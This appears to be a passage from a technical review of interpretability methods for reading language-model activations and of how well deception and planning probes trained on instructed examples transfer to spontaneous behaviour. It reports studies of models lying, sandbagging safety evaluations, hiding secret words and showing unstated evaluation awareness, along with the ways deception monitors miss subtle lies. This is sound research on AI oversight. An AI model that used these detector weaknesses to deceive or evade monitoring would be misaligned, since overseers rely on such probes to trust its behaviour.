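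J-lens readouts are also noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the Claude models' layers, and in the last few layers they switch to showing the next token. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the range identified in the Claude study, 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth, instead of selecting layers by their scores. In a 34-layer model this would be about layers 13 to 31. Fixing the range in advance avoids the inflated scores that come from searching for the best layer, although the range may not be the same in every model.

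A lens also has to match the model it reads. *Silent Dissent* started from a public J-lens for Gemma, which had been made from the base model, the version not yet trained to follow instructions. The experimenters therefore made a new lens from the instruction-tuned model, using 100 text sequences, and kept the public one as a secondary check.

The J-lens's most serious limit for studying unprompted processes is that it detects only what a model is disposed to say. A model can use information without being disposed to name it, as in the earlier examples of line length and verb tense. It may therefore represent a planned word in a form the J-lens misses. A supervised probe might find that form, since the probe's labels don't have to correspond to anything the model would say.

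### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained oracles for Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle started as a copy of the model whose activations it would read.

The oracle receives a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?", in which the question marks hold places for two activations. After the oracle's second layer, the system adds one activation to the residual stream at each placeholder:

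h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation to be read, and the double bars denote a vector's length. If h has length 10 and v has length 50, the system shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. The oracle therefore receives the activation's direction but not its original length.

The training set had about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the oracle answered questions about the system prompt behind a conversation, such as what tone the assistant had been told to adopt. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a review was positive. In the third, which needs no human labels, it received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens of ordinary text and had to predict up to 20 tokens just before or after them.

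Oracles therefore don't fully avoid the problem of prompted training data. The system-prompt examples get their labels from instructions, as prompted deception data do, and some of the activations come from the system prompt itself, so an oracle can learn to answer questions about these examples by detecting the instruction. The other two tasks make its training broader than an ordinary probe's, but neither has labels for planning or unstated recall.

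Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In the Taboo task, 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B had each been fine-tuned (trained further) to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method, even though it had never received activations from a fine-tuned model. In another task, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction that it had been trained not to reveal. The oracle identified the instruction 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the best interpretability baseline. On three of the paper's four main tasks, oracles matched or beat the best alternative of any kind.

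These results show that an oracle can recover information absent from the prompt, but not that its individual answers are reliable. Only 21 per cent of the answers about the secret word were correct. The oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues found that they often answered even when their confidence was low. Further training doesn't necessarily help, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) found that it can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts.

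The wording of the question can also affect the results. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* and found that simple rewordings could shift evaluation scores by 10 per cent in either direction. They used one narrow question dataset, which probably made the problem worse. An investigator who asks "Which rhyme has the model chosen?" should therefore try several phrasings, including some that don't assume the model has chosen one.

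### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, introduced natural language autoencoders to describe activations without being given a question about them. An autoencoder compresses its input into a code and rebuilds the input from that code. Here the input is an activation and the code is an English passage of up to about 500 tokens.

The system has two parts. The activation verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives the activation in place of one token's embedding and writes a description z. The activation reconstructor is a copy of the target model's layers up to the one being read. It receives only the description and produces an estimate of the original activation. Joint training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

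loss = average of ‖h − reconstruction(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning. The verbaliser's reward is higher when the reconstructor recovers the activation more accurately from the verbaliser's description.

The researchers report each autoencoder's success as the fraction of variance it explains. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.50 and the autoencoder gives 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50, or 0.7. The autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

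This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The description is in English because both parts first learned from summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5. The summariser was instructed to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at the point where each text stopped. A penalty during reinforcement learning then kept the verbaliser close to the style of those summaries.

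This first stage could bias a test of planning. A summariser that reads the first line of a couplet can infer that a rhyme is due, and might suggest one, without access to the target model's activations. The verbaliser may therefore start by writing what a careful reader would expect. Reinforcement learning corrects a wrong guess only if the guess makes the reconstruction worse.

The evaluations gave mixed results. On classification questions, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's accuracy rose from 83 to 86 per cent during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all five of their tasks with known answers. The descriptions also contained false claims about the text at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat throughout training. For instance, one description of a passage about Korean historical records named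 a source the passage didn't mention. Claims about broad themes were more accurate than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several token positions were more likely to be true.

The researchers also measured evaluation awareness by reading 50 random tokens from each transcript and counting the transcript as aware if any description mentioned a test. The measured rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4 per cent on a control set of ordinary coding sessions. On seven of those 10 evaluations, the model never said that it suspected a test. The rate rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness. But in a test that tempted the model to commit blackmail, the measured rate was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it suspected a test, apparently because 50 tokens were too small a sample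 of a long response.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (October 2026), Šekrst and Geld argued that successfully reconstructing an activation from a description doesn't show that the description is true. Reconstruction, they argued, requires the description to pick out the activation, but not to state what the activation does in the model's computation.

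One of their examples describes a state that is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and in which the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to find the right vector from the list of words alone. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the score. Replacing it with a false claim about the state's purpose would lower the score only to the extent that the new words moved the reconstructed vector.

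They apply the same argument to evaluation awareness. The experiments show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but they don't establish that this state is a belief about being tested, because a representation of artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses to be checked by other methods. They also found that deleting true claims from a description harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, which suggests that the score has some connection to truth. Šekrst and Geld reply that the claims tested were all about the input text, not the model's processing. False claims related to the text also helped reconstruction more than unrelated ones did, as one would expect if the score depended on similarity instead of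 truth.

A causal test is a better answer to the critique. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a description of a planned rhyme, turned both versions back into activations and added the difference to the model's own activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld accept this kind of evidence but note that it comes from the intervention, not the reconstruction score. They propose reporting claims about a state's role separately and marking them unverified until they pass such a test. Their objection is strongest for hidden beliefs and goals, where it is hard to know what a successful intervention would prove. A planned rhyme is easier to check because the plan implies a specific output.

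*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a related weakness on one released autoencoder, using the reconstructor to measure which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The activation's own description scored higher than one from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, the original scored higher only 60.2 per cent of the time, which is compatible with chance given 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points.

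The experiment treats the autoencoder's original description as true, but such descriptions often contain errors. If some of the originals were wrong, a failure to prefer them is weaker evidence against the autoencoder. The result still matters for planning and recall, where the candidate descriptions may differ by one word. An autoencoder could correctly indicate that an activation comes from a couplet about a soldier but be unreliable about whether the model plans to end it with "fight" or "light".

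### Reading the state or guessing from the text

Learned decoders can also succeed without finding the hidden state the investigator is looking for. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes text inversion, in which an oracle infers the surrounding text from the activation and answers from that text. Suppose an oracle receives an activation from "the number of legs on the animal that spins webs". It may recover the phrase "spins webs" and infer "spider" itself. It would then give the right answer even if the target model had never represented "spider".

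A linear probe is much less able to make such inferences because it only computes a weighted sum. It can still detect a cue such as "webs", but it cannot combine that cue with stored facts about animals. A learned decoder's broad knowledge makes it flexible but also makes its correct answers harder to interpret.

Researchers have tried to rule out text inversion by testing decoders on facts that aren't in the text. In PersonaQA, a test from *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), a model learns facts about fictional people through fine-tuning. The decoder then reads activations from a prompt that contains only a person's name, and has to report a fact such as that person's favourite food. Earlier decoders did not beat chance by a significant margin. On their own version of the test, Karvonen and colleagues' oracles scored about 14 per cent on the open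 models, compared with about 5 per cent without oracle training. They scored 35 per cent on Claude Haiku 3.5.

Experiments with secret words provide similar evidence for autoencoders. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalisers to 12 Taboo models without retraining them, and the verbalisers' descriptions contained the secret word at 14 to 27 per cent of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) had the verbaliser describe the difference between a Taboo model's activations and the original model's, and recovered the secret word for most of the Taboo models.

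So decoders can read some information that is not in the text, but they may not do so when the text suggests an answer, as it nearly always does in couplets and two-step questions. *Building Better Activation Oracles* addresses this during training. A separate language model splits a target model's written reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part. The question is hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations.

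An investigator can take similar precautions when testing, such as giving another language model the same text without the activations and asking it the same question. If it answers "fight" as often as the decoder does, the decoder's correct answers are weak evidence of planning. Couplets that the target model finishes with an unexpected rhyme are more informative, because a decoder that guesses from the text will tend to name the obvious word. The investigator can also remove the direction for "fight" from the activation before passing it to the decoder. If the answer is still "fight", the decoder may be guessing, although the word could be represented along other directions.

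### Which readout to use

For a planned word or an unstated entity with a one-token name, the J-lens is a good check on a probe trained on prompted behaviour, because the J-lens doesn't depend on the probe's training prompts. If both detect "fight" before the model writes it, the wording of those prompts is less likely to explain the probe's result. If only the probe detects it, the probe may be responding to a surface cue, or the word may be represented in a form the J-lens misses.

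Learned decoders are more useful when the investigator doesn't know what to look for or when the content takes more than one word to express. They also take more compute, since an autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, while a linear probe computes only one weighted sum. A practical approach is therefore to use a decoder on a few activations to suggest candidates, then test them with a probe and an intervention.

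| Readout | What it learns from | What it can name | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | Labelled examples, often of instructed behaviour | The concept in the labels | Detects the wording or format of the training prompts |
| Logit lens | No extra training | Any single token | Gives misleading words in early layers |
| Tuned lens | The model's final predictions | Any single token | Shows the answer instead of the intermediate step |
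| J-lens | Average effects on present and later output, over generic text | Any single token the model is disposed to say | Misses information the model uses but is not disposed to name |
| Activation oracle | Questions about system prompts and text, and prediction of nearby tokens | Whatever the question asks for | Gives a confident guess based on the text or the question |
| Natural language autoencoder | Summaries of text, then reconstruction of activations | Anything a short passage can describe | Gets the theme right but details wrong, or makes untested claims about what a state does |

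## Measuring transfer where both settings can be labelled: deception

Researchers have labelled both instructed and spontaneous lies, so deception shows how to measure transfer properly. A complete test needs two probes, one trained on each kind of lie, and a score for each probe on both kinds:

| | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructed lies | Ceiling for instructed lies | Transfer to spontaneous lies |
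| Trained on spontaneous lies | Transfer to instructed lies | Ceiling for spontaneous lies |

The top-right score matters most to anyone monitoring a deployed model, and the score below it is the ceiling for judging it.

### The first test

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues ran the first such test in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained a probe on paired instructions, a method Natarajan and colleagues later reused, and applied it to scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The probe's AUROC on such datasets was above 0.96, which is surprisingly high given that its training data contained only simple facts.

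The probe also flagged some completely honest answers. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) confirmed this in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* and found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play. The probes may therefore partly distinguish imaginative writing from factual statements.

Natarajan and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B and also measured the ceilings. The instructed probe's AUROC averaged 0.689 but varied widely. It scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt instructs the model to lie, but only 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict facts they otherwise state correctly, it scored 0.374, worse than chance.

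Probes trained on 80 per cent of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained information that separated lies from honest answers, and the instructed probe missed much of it. But a probe trained on part of a dataset can learn that dataset's quirks, so some of this information may not be about deception.

### All four combinations

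Luikham measured all four scores on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. In one instructed example, the model plays a delivery-fleet operator who knows that a vehicle needed remote help to finish a delivery. The system prompt instructs the model to answer deceptively by fabricating, and the user asks whether the vehicle completed the delivery autonomously. In one spontaneous example, the model's role is to compile a factory's safety logs, knowing that a failed guard led to an injury. The prompt includes a warning that reporting this will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines, but no instruction on what to do.

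The table shows balanced accuracy at layer 35, with the spontaneous scores averaged over three runs.

| | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.893 |
| Trained on spontaneous lies | 0.980 | 0.934 |

Retention is the transfer score divided by the ceiling for the same test set. For the instructed probe on spontaneous lies,

retention = 0.893 / 0.934 = 0.956

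This makes the loss look smaller than it is, because guessing already gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A coin toss would have a retention of 0.5/0.934, or 0.54. Subtracting chance from both scores gives

(0.893 − 0.5) / (0.934 − 0.5) = 0.393 / 0.434 = 0.906

The probe trained on instructed lies lost about 9 per cent of the achievable improvement over guessing when tested on spontaneous lies. The probe trained on spontaneous lies had a retention of 0.980 on instructed lies, or 0.960 after subtracting chance.

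The instructed probe's extra errors were all missed lies. It missed 18 per cent of spontaneous lies, compared with 9 per cent for the spontaneous probe, while both wrongly flagged between 3 and 5 per cent of honest answers. A different threshold would recover only some of this loss, because the instructed probe also ranked answers less accurately. Its AUROC was 0.918, against a ceiling of 0.981, so it scored the lie below the honest answer in about 8 per cent of pairs instead of 2 per cent.

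Luikham also trained probes to identify the type of lie. Here the instructed probe did far worse:

| Type of answer | Instructed probe on spontaneous answers | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 0.164 | 0.925 |
| Omission | 0.393 | 0.771 |
| Honest | 0.995 | 0.945 |

The type probe recognised almost every honest answer but identified only about one in six fabrications. This comparison is also harsher than the binary one because Luikham trained the type probe on response tokens, whereas the best binary score came from a probe trained on the last token of the prompt. Still, the result suggests that a probe trained on instructed examples can detect that something is wrong without being able to identify what. A probe for the content of a plan would need to do the second, harder task.

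The directions overlap only partly. At layer 35, the instructed and spontaneous directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, compared with a chance level of 0.011. Luikham interprets this as a shared component. The similarity is too low for the directions to be interchangeable, but it isn't strong evidence of two different concepts, because Noël's directions for evaluation awareness had an average similarity of 0.37 when only the wording of the prompts differed.

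### Choosing the layer and the token

Luikham's result of 0.893 depends on reading the right layer. The next table shows the results of one run at five layers.

| Layer | Instructed probe on instructed lies | Instructed probe on spontaneous lies | Ceiling for spontaneous lies | Retention after subtracting chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.918 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.914 | 0.00 |
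| 30 | 1.000 | 0.638 | 0.922 | 0.33 |
| 35 | 1.000 | 0.873 | 0.929 | 0.87 |
| 40 | 1.000 | 0.851 | 0.922 | 0.83 |

An investigator with only instructed examples would have no reason to prefer layer 35 to layer 20, because the probe is perfect on those examples at every layer. Picking one of the five layers at random would give, on average, a balanced accuracy of about 0.67 and a retention of about 0.41 after subtracting chance. The best layer's figure therefore estimates how well the instructed probe can do when labels from the target setting are used to choose the layer. Planning and recall have no such labels, so the average for a random pick may be the fairer guide.

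The balanced accuracy of exactly 0.500 at layers 20 and 25 might be due only to a wrong threshold, since a probe that puts every answer in the same class gets that score. But finding a better threshold would still require some knowledge of the target setting.

The same problem arose when von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested probes from earlier work on role-play in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They normally chose the earliest layer with the highest score on held-out training data. For two of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes, this meant using layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B, which are too early to be useful. So they chose later layers using a separate dataset of deceptive role-play, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had done. For the probe trained on paired instructions, moving from layer 4 to layer 22 raised the AUROC on the models' role-played answers from 0.645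 to 0.862.

Fixing the layer in advance would avoid this problem. The middle layer is a common choice, and in Luikham's 80-layer model it would have given 0.851, almost as good as the best layer. But the middle layer may not suit planning, so reporting the score at every layer is still safer.

Token position raises the same difficulty. Luikham's instructed probe transferred best when it was trained on the last prompt token and applied to the response tokens. An investigator would be unlikely to choose this combination without testing it on spontaneous lies. The spontaneous probe detected very little at the last prompt token, with a balanced accuracy of 0.530 and an AUROC of 0.604. Either the model had not decided to lie before it began to answer, or a linear probe could not detect the decision. A planning probe also has to work before the relevant output exists, so its results may be just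 as sensitive to position.

### The opposite result for steering

Luikham also tested the causal effect of the directions by adding them to the residual stream while the model answered, which is called steering. The table shows the judge model's deception scores, out of 100, for directions taken from the last prompt token.

| Prompt and direction of push | Without steering | Instructed direction | Spontaneous direction |
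|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous prompts, towards fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Spontaneous prompts, towards omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
| Prompts demanding honesty, towards fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Prompts demanding fabrication, away from it | 92.8 | 6.9 | 37.8 |

The probe trained on spontaneous deception transferred better as a detector, but the direction from instructed deception was generally better at changing behaviour, except for omission on spontaneous prompts. Luikham suggests that instructed deception is more explicit in the model's activations, so its directions have larger effects.

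Steering away from fabrication also worked on the few spontaneous scenarios where the model had fabricated. The instructed direction made 97 per cent of these answers honest and the spontaneous direction 86 per cent. Random directions of the same strength made 35 per cent honest, so some of the change did not depend on which direction was used.

The best steering directions came from the token where spontaneous lies were almost undetectable, so a direction can control a behaviour without detecting it well. If a direction learned from instructed planning made a model plan, that would not show that a probe using the same direction could detect unprompted planning.

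### Ranking lies and flagging them

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski et al., 2026) found a much larger gap between instructed and spontaneous lies. Its detectors select which of a model's answers an expensive reviewer should check during training. Each is a logistic regression on middle-layer activations at the end of an answer. The prompts come from DolusChat, a dataset in which the system prompt contains a damaging fact and the user asks a question that invites the model to reveal or hide it.

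To collect lies in the model's own words, the researchers usually instructed it to deceive, but sometimes it lied without such an instruction. These spontaneous lies made up 271 of the 2,979 lies in the test set for Llama 3.1 8B, and 122 of the 2,928 for Llama 3.3 70B.

Hollinsworth and colleagues used a paired AUROC, the probability that a lie scores above the truthful answer to the same prompt. They did so because an ordinary AUROC compares every lie with every honest answer. The model may lie spontaneously only in certain scenarios, so a detector could get a high ordinary AUROC by responding to the scenarios rather than the lies. For prompted lies, the paired AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00. The table shows the results for spontaneous lies.

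| Model | Detector trained on the model's own answers | Detector trained on answers from people or other models |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.72 | 0.53 |

This failure did not show in the overall AUROC, which pooled both kinds of lie and was 0.94 for the small model and 0.98 for the large one. Only about 4 per cent of the large model's lies were spontaneous, although these are the cases that matter most. A detector that ranked every instructed lie perfectly and scored the spontaneous ones at random would therefore also have an AUROC of 0.98 (0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5).

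At the threshold used in deployment, the detector flagged 9 per cent of the small model's spontaneous lies and 2 per cent of the large model's. Four examples of lies it missed help to separate failures of ranking from failures of the threshold.

| Subject of the question | Model | Score of truthful answer | Score of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security of a diplomatic convoy | 8B | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Food deliveries to a refugee shelter | 8B | 0.20 | 0.16 |
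| Changes to a social media algorithm | 70B | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Safety of donated shipments | 70B | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In the algorithm example, the detector scored the lie higher than the truthful answer, but both scores were far below the threshold, so it missed the lie. A lower threshold would fix this case but not the convoy or food delivery examples, where any threshold that caught the lie would also flag the truthful answer.

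Hollinsworth and colleagues don't treat the result as strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the missed lies are subtle. Many work by omission, euphemism or selective framing, and several reveal the damaging fact almost as plainly as the truthful answer does. In the shipment example, explosives disguised as religious artefacts had passed a checkpoint undetected, and both answers disclose this in nearly the same words. The answer labelled truthful even begins with the claim that all shipments arrived "without incident".

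The experiment also doesn't include a detector trained only on spontaneous lies to set a ceiling on performance, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from the mostly instructed training data.

*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a clearer case of a threshold failing to transfer. It uses Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers that four open models produced themselves. In the benchmark's hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does know. On Llama 3.3 70B, an instructed probe at layer 20 had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers above lies. A probe trained the same way at the middle layer ranked the answers well, but it flagged no lies when its threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of answers to ordinary instructions.

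An investigator can set a new threshold using honest answers from the target setting, without labelled lies. Al Zami and colleagues tried this with six detectors, again allowing each to flag 1 per cent of honest answers. The highest share of lies that any detector caught on any of the four models was 47 per cent. Resetting the threshold can recover lies that a probe ranks above honest answers, but most of these probes do not rank lies well enough to work with so few false alarms.

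### Role-play and disobedience

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on false statements that models make in character. They gave three open models 15 personas, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Each model answered the same factual questions in character and as an ordinary assistant, which produced 8,916 answers in total. The prompts described the persona but did not tell the model what to answer, so these cases fall between instructed and spontaneous deception.

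Most of the earlier probes separated true answers from false ones reasonably well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3 70B. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed an assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed just by detecting which prompt was used. The researchers removed this cue by placing both kinds of answer after the persona prompt. The table shows the results for four of the earlier probes and a new one the researchers designed.

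| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Same persona prompt | Disobedience test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Characters with a reason to lie or tell the truth | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after instructed lies and honest answers | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Pairs of answers from DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
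| The new probe's training set | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column comes from a test in which the true answer disobeys an instruction. For example, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe compares "(13)" with "[11]". All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance, so they tended to classify the true but disobedient answer as the lie. The exception was a probe built from the question "Are you being deceptive?", which scored 0.956 on this test but 0.196 on the original role-play answers.

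Paired instructions make this mistake easy to learn. All the statements in that training set are true, so any statement that comes after an instruction to deceive disobeys it. The probe can separate the classes by detecting disobedience instead of deception. An example from Natarajan and colleagues fits this explanation. They prompted a model to protect Boeing's reputation, and the user asked whether the company had known about software problems before two fatal crashes. The standard probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest the probe may respond to telling the truth where a lie would be proper.

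The new probe was trained on simple true and false statements, and on questions with a system prompt telling the model to answer wrongly. Answering these questions truthfully always meant disobeying the prompt, so obedience could not serve as a sign of honesty. The probe's perfect score on the disobedience test is therefore unsurprising, since its training was designed to remove that shortcut. Its score under the shared persona prompt is better evidence, because its training did not include role-play. But removing the known shortcuts may not be enough. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on the disobedience test and two similar ones but scored only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt.

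These results also depend on what counts as a lie. Von Klinski and colleagues treat any statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model would say as an ordinary assistant. A probe that follows the flat-earther's beliefs fails by this standard, even though the model may not intend to deceive anyone. These failures are evidence about how well probes detect falsehoods, but weaker evidence about how well they detect deceptive intent.

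### Why instructed probes lose accuracy

Instructed lies may simply produce a stronger version of the same signal. Suppose the scores of lies and honest answers follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.98 corresponds to a separation of 2.9. If spontaneous lies produced half the signal, the AUROC would fall to 0.85, and at a quarter of the signal it would be 0.70. A weaker signal therefore damages the ranking as well as the threshold, and it could account for much of the gap that Hollinsworth and colleagues found.

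It explains Luikham's results less completely. The spontaneous probe had an AUROC of 0.981 on spontaneous lies, so the signal was strong along at least one direction. The instructed probe lost accuracy partly because it used a different direction.

Noisy labels, the problem Smith and colleagues raised, are another possible explanation. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) reports that some labels were wrong in the setting that includes the denials of hazardous knowledge. Random errors in the test labels would lower both the ceiling and the transfer score, so they should affect retention less. Such errors also pull an AUROC towards 0.5 but not past it, so they can't explain a score of 0.12.

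Luikham proposes that noise in the training labels may even have helped the spontaneous probe, by making it rely less on features specific to its setting. An investigator could test this by changing a random 15 per cent of the instructed labels and retraining the instructed probe. If the noise helps, the retrained probe should transfer better.

The best evidence that the concepts differ comes from lies in which a model denies knowing the answer. Al Zami and colleagues had models play deceptive and honest characters and took the difference between the average activations. They then tested these directions on 78 lies and 112 honest answers from Llama 3.3 70B, all of which read "I do not know the answer." The directions were no better than random ones at separating the lies from the honest answers. They did no better on Qwen. On Gemma they reached only the edge of the random range, and on Mistral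 one of the three main directions exceeded it. In the full dataset, checking whether an answer denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. A direction from role-played deception can therefore score well on these lies by responding to the words of a denial.

The researchers also built a direction without using deceptive characters, by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could answer, each followed by the same denial. This direction separated the lies from the identical honest answers on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Whether the model had the answer was more useful for detecting these lies than whether it was behaving like a deceptive character.

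## Testing a probe on unprompted planning

Reading a line of verse doesn't show whether the model planned it, so researchers who study planning use the line's last word as a proxy label. They let the model finish a rhyming couplet, then check whether a probe could have predicted that word before the line began. A judge can label lies more directly, by reading the answer.

### The couplet test

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, ran this test on three families of open models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets on varied subjects and cut each one off after the first line. A typical prompt introduces a rhyming couplet, gives the line "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and ends with a line break. The tested model then writes the second line, such as "and hoped that dawn would end the night", and the last word of that line is the label.

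The probe reads the activation at the line break, which is a token of its own called the newline. (Some models merge it with the comma before it.) At this point the model has processed the whole first line and written none of the second, and the rhyme word is on average eight tokens away. Because the answer could be any word, the probe has one row of weights for each token in the vocabulary:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

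The probe is a logistic regression with many classes instead of two. At every layer, Ma and Rui trained it on 1,000 couplets and tested it on the other 200.

They made two comparisons to show that the score was meaningful. On ordinary text, the same kind of probe predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a baseline that used only token frequencies. Within the couplets, they compared probes on the newline and on the tokens after it. In the largest models, a probe on the newline was more accurate than one on the first word of the second line. The reverse would be expected if information about the ending simply built up as the ending approached. The gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to 0.38 in the 27-billion one. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest, at 32 and 70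 billion.

The model was prompted to write a couplet but not to plan, so this probe was trained and tested on unprompted planning. Its score is therefore a ceiling for judging how well a probe trained on instructed planning works in this setting.

### A sound or a word

The second line must rhyme with the first. If the first line ends in "fright", attention can copy the "-ight" sound to the newline without the model having chosen a word to end the second line. Ma and Rui acknowledge that this might explain their probe's accuracy.

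A probe that detects only the rhyme sound could do well on Ma and Rui's two main measures, which are whether the correct word is among the probe's top five guesses and whether its guess rhymes. Suppose that after lines ending in "fright", a model ends its own line on "night" 40 per cent of the time, on "light" 30 per cent, and on "sight", "bright" and "flight" 10 per cent each. The probe could always list these five words in that order. Its top five would always include the correct word, and its first guess would be right 40 per cent of the time, even though it detects nothing about which of the five the model has chosen.

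A fairer test compares couplets whose first lines end in the same word but whose second lines end in different words. If half of the second lines end in "fight" and half in "light", a probe that detects only the rhyme sound has an AUROC of 0.5.

Such couplets are hard to collect. The newline activation depends only on the text before it, so if the model sometimes follows one first line with "fight" and sometimes with "light", both endings come from the same activation and no probe can distinguish them. The investigator needs different first lines, each of which nearly always leads to one ending. But those lines contain clues to their endings. A line about a soldier suggests "fight" to any reader, and a probe could succeed by detecting the mention of a soldier, so only a causal test can show that the model has settled on a word.

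### Forward and backward planning

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model creates a representation at an early position that encodes properties of a later word. In backward planning, it uses that representation to choose the words in between. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) uses the same two terms, but its definition of forward planning also requires that the representation cause the later word and that at least one other token come between them.

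They argue that predicting a future word with a probe is not enough to show planning. A probe could predict many future tokens when a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, but counting in twos needs no plan. Forward planning is not enough by their standard either. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the word in between, "is", would be the same for any capital.

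The articles "a" and "an" make a better test because they depend on the noun that follows. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the answer is "an accountant". Because "a" is more common, a model can reliably get "an" right only if its choice depends on a noun it has yet to write. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The two smallest models, at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, always wrote "a".

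To find out why, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, networks that stand in for parts of the model and split its computation into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features for "accountant" were active before the model wrote the article. Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and multiplying their activations by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had chosen the wrong article. The effect was much weaker when the rest of the network could not respond to the change. The noun therefore seems to influence the article through intermediate features instead of directly raising the score of "an".

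Small models showed a lack of backward planning in a similar task, where the prompt described animals leaving until one remained. They could work out the number but did not use it to choose the verb, and wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

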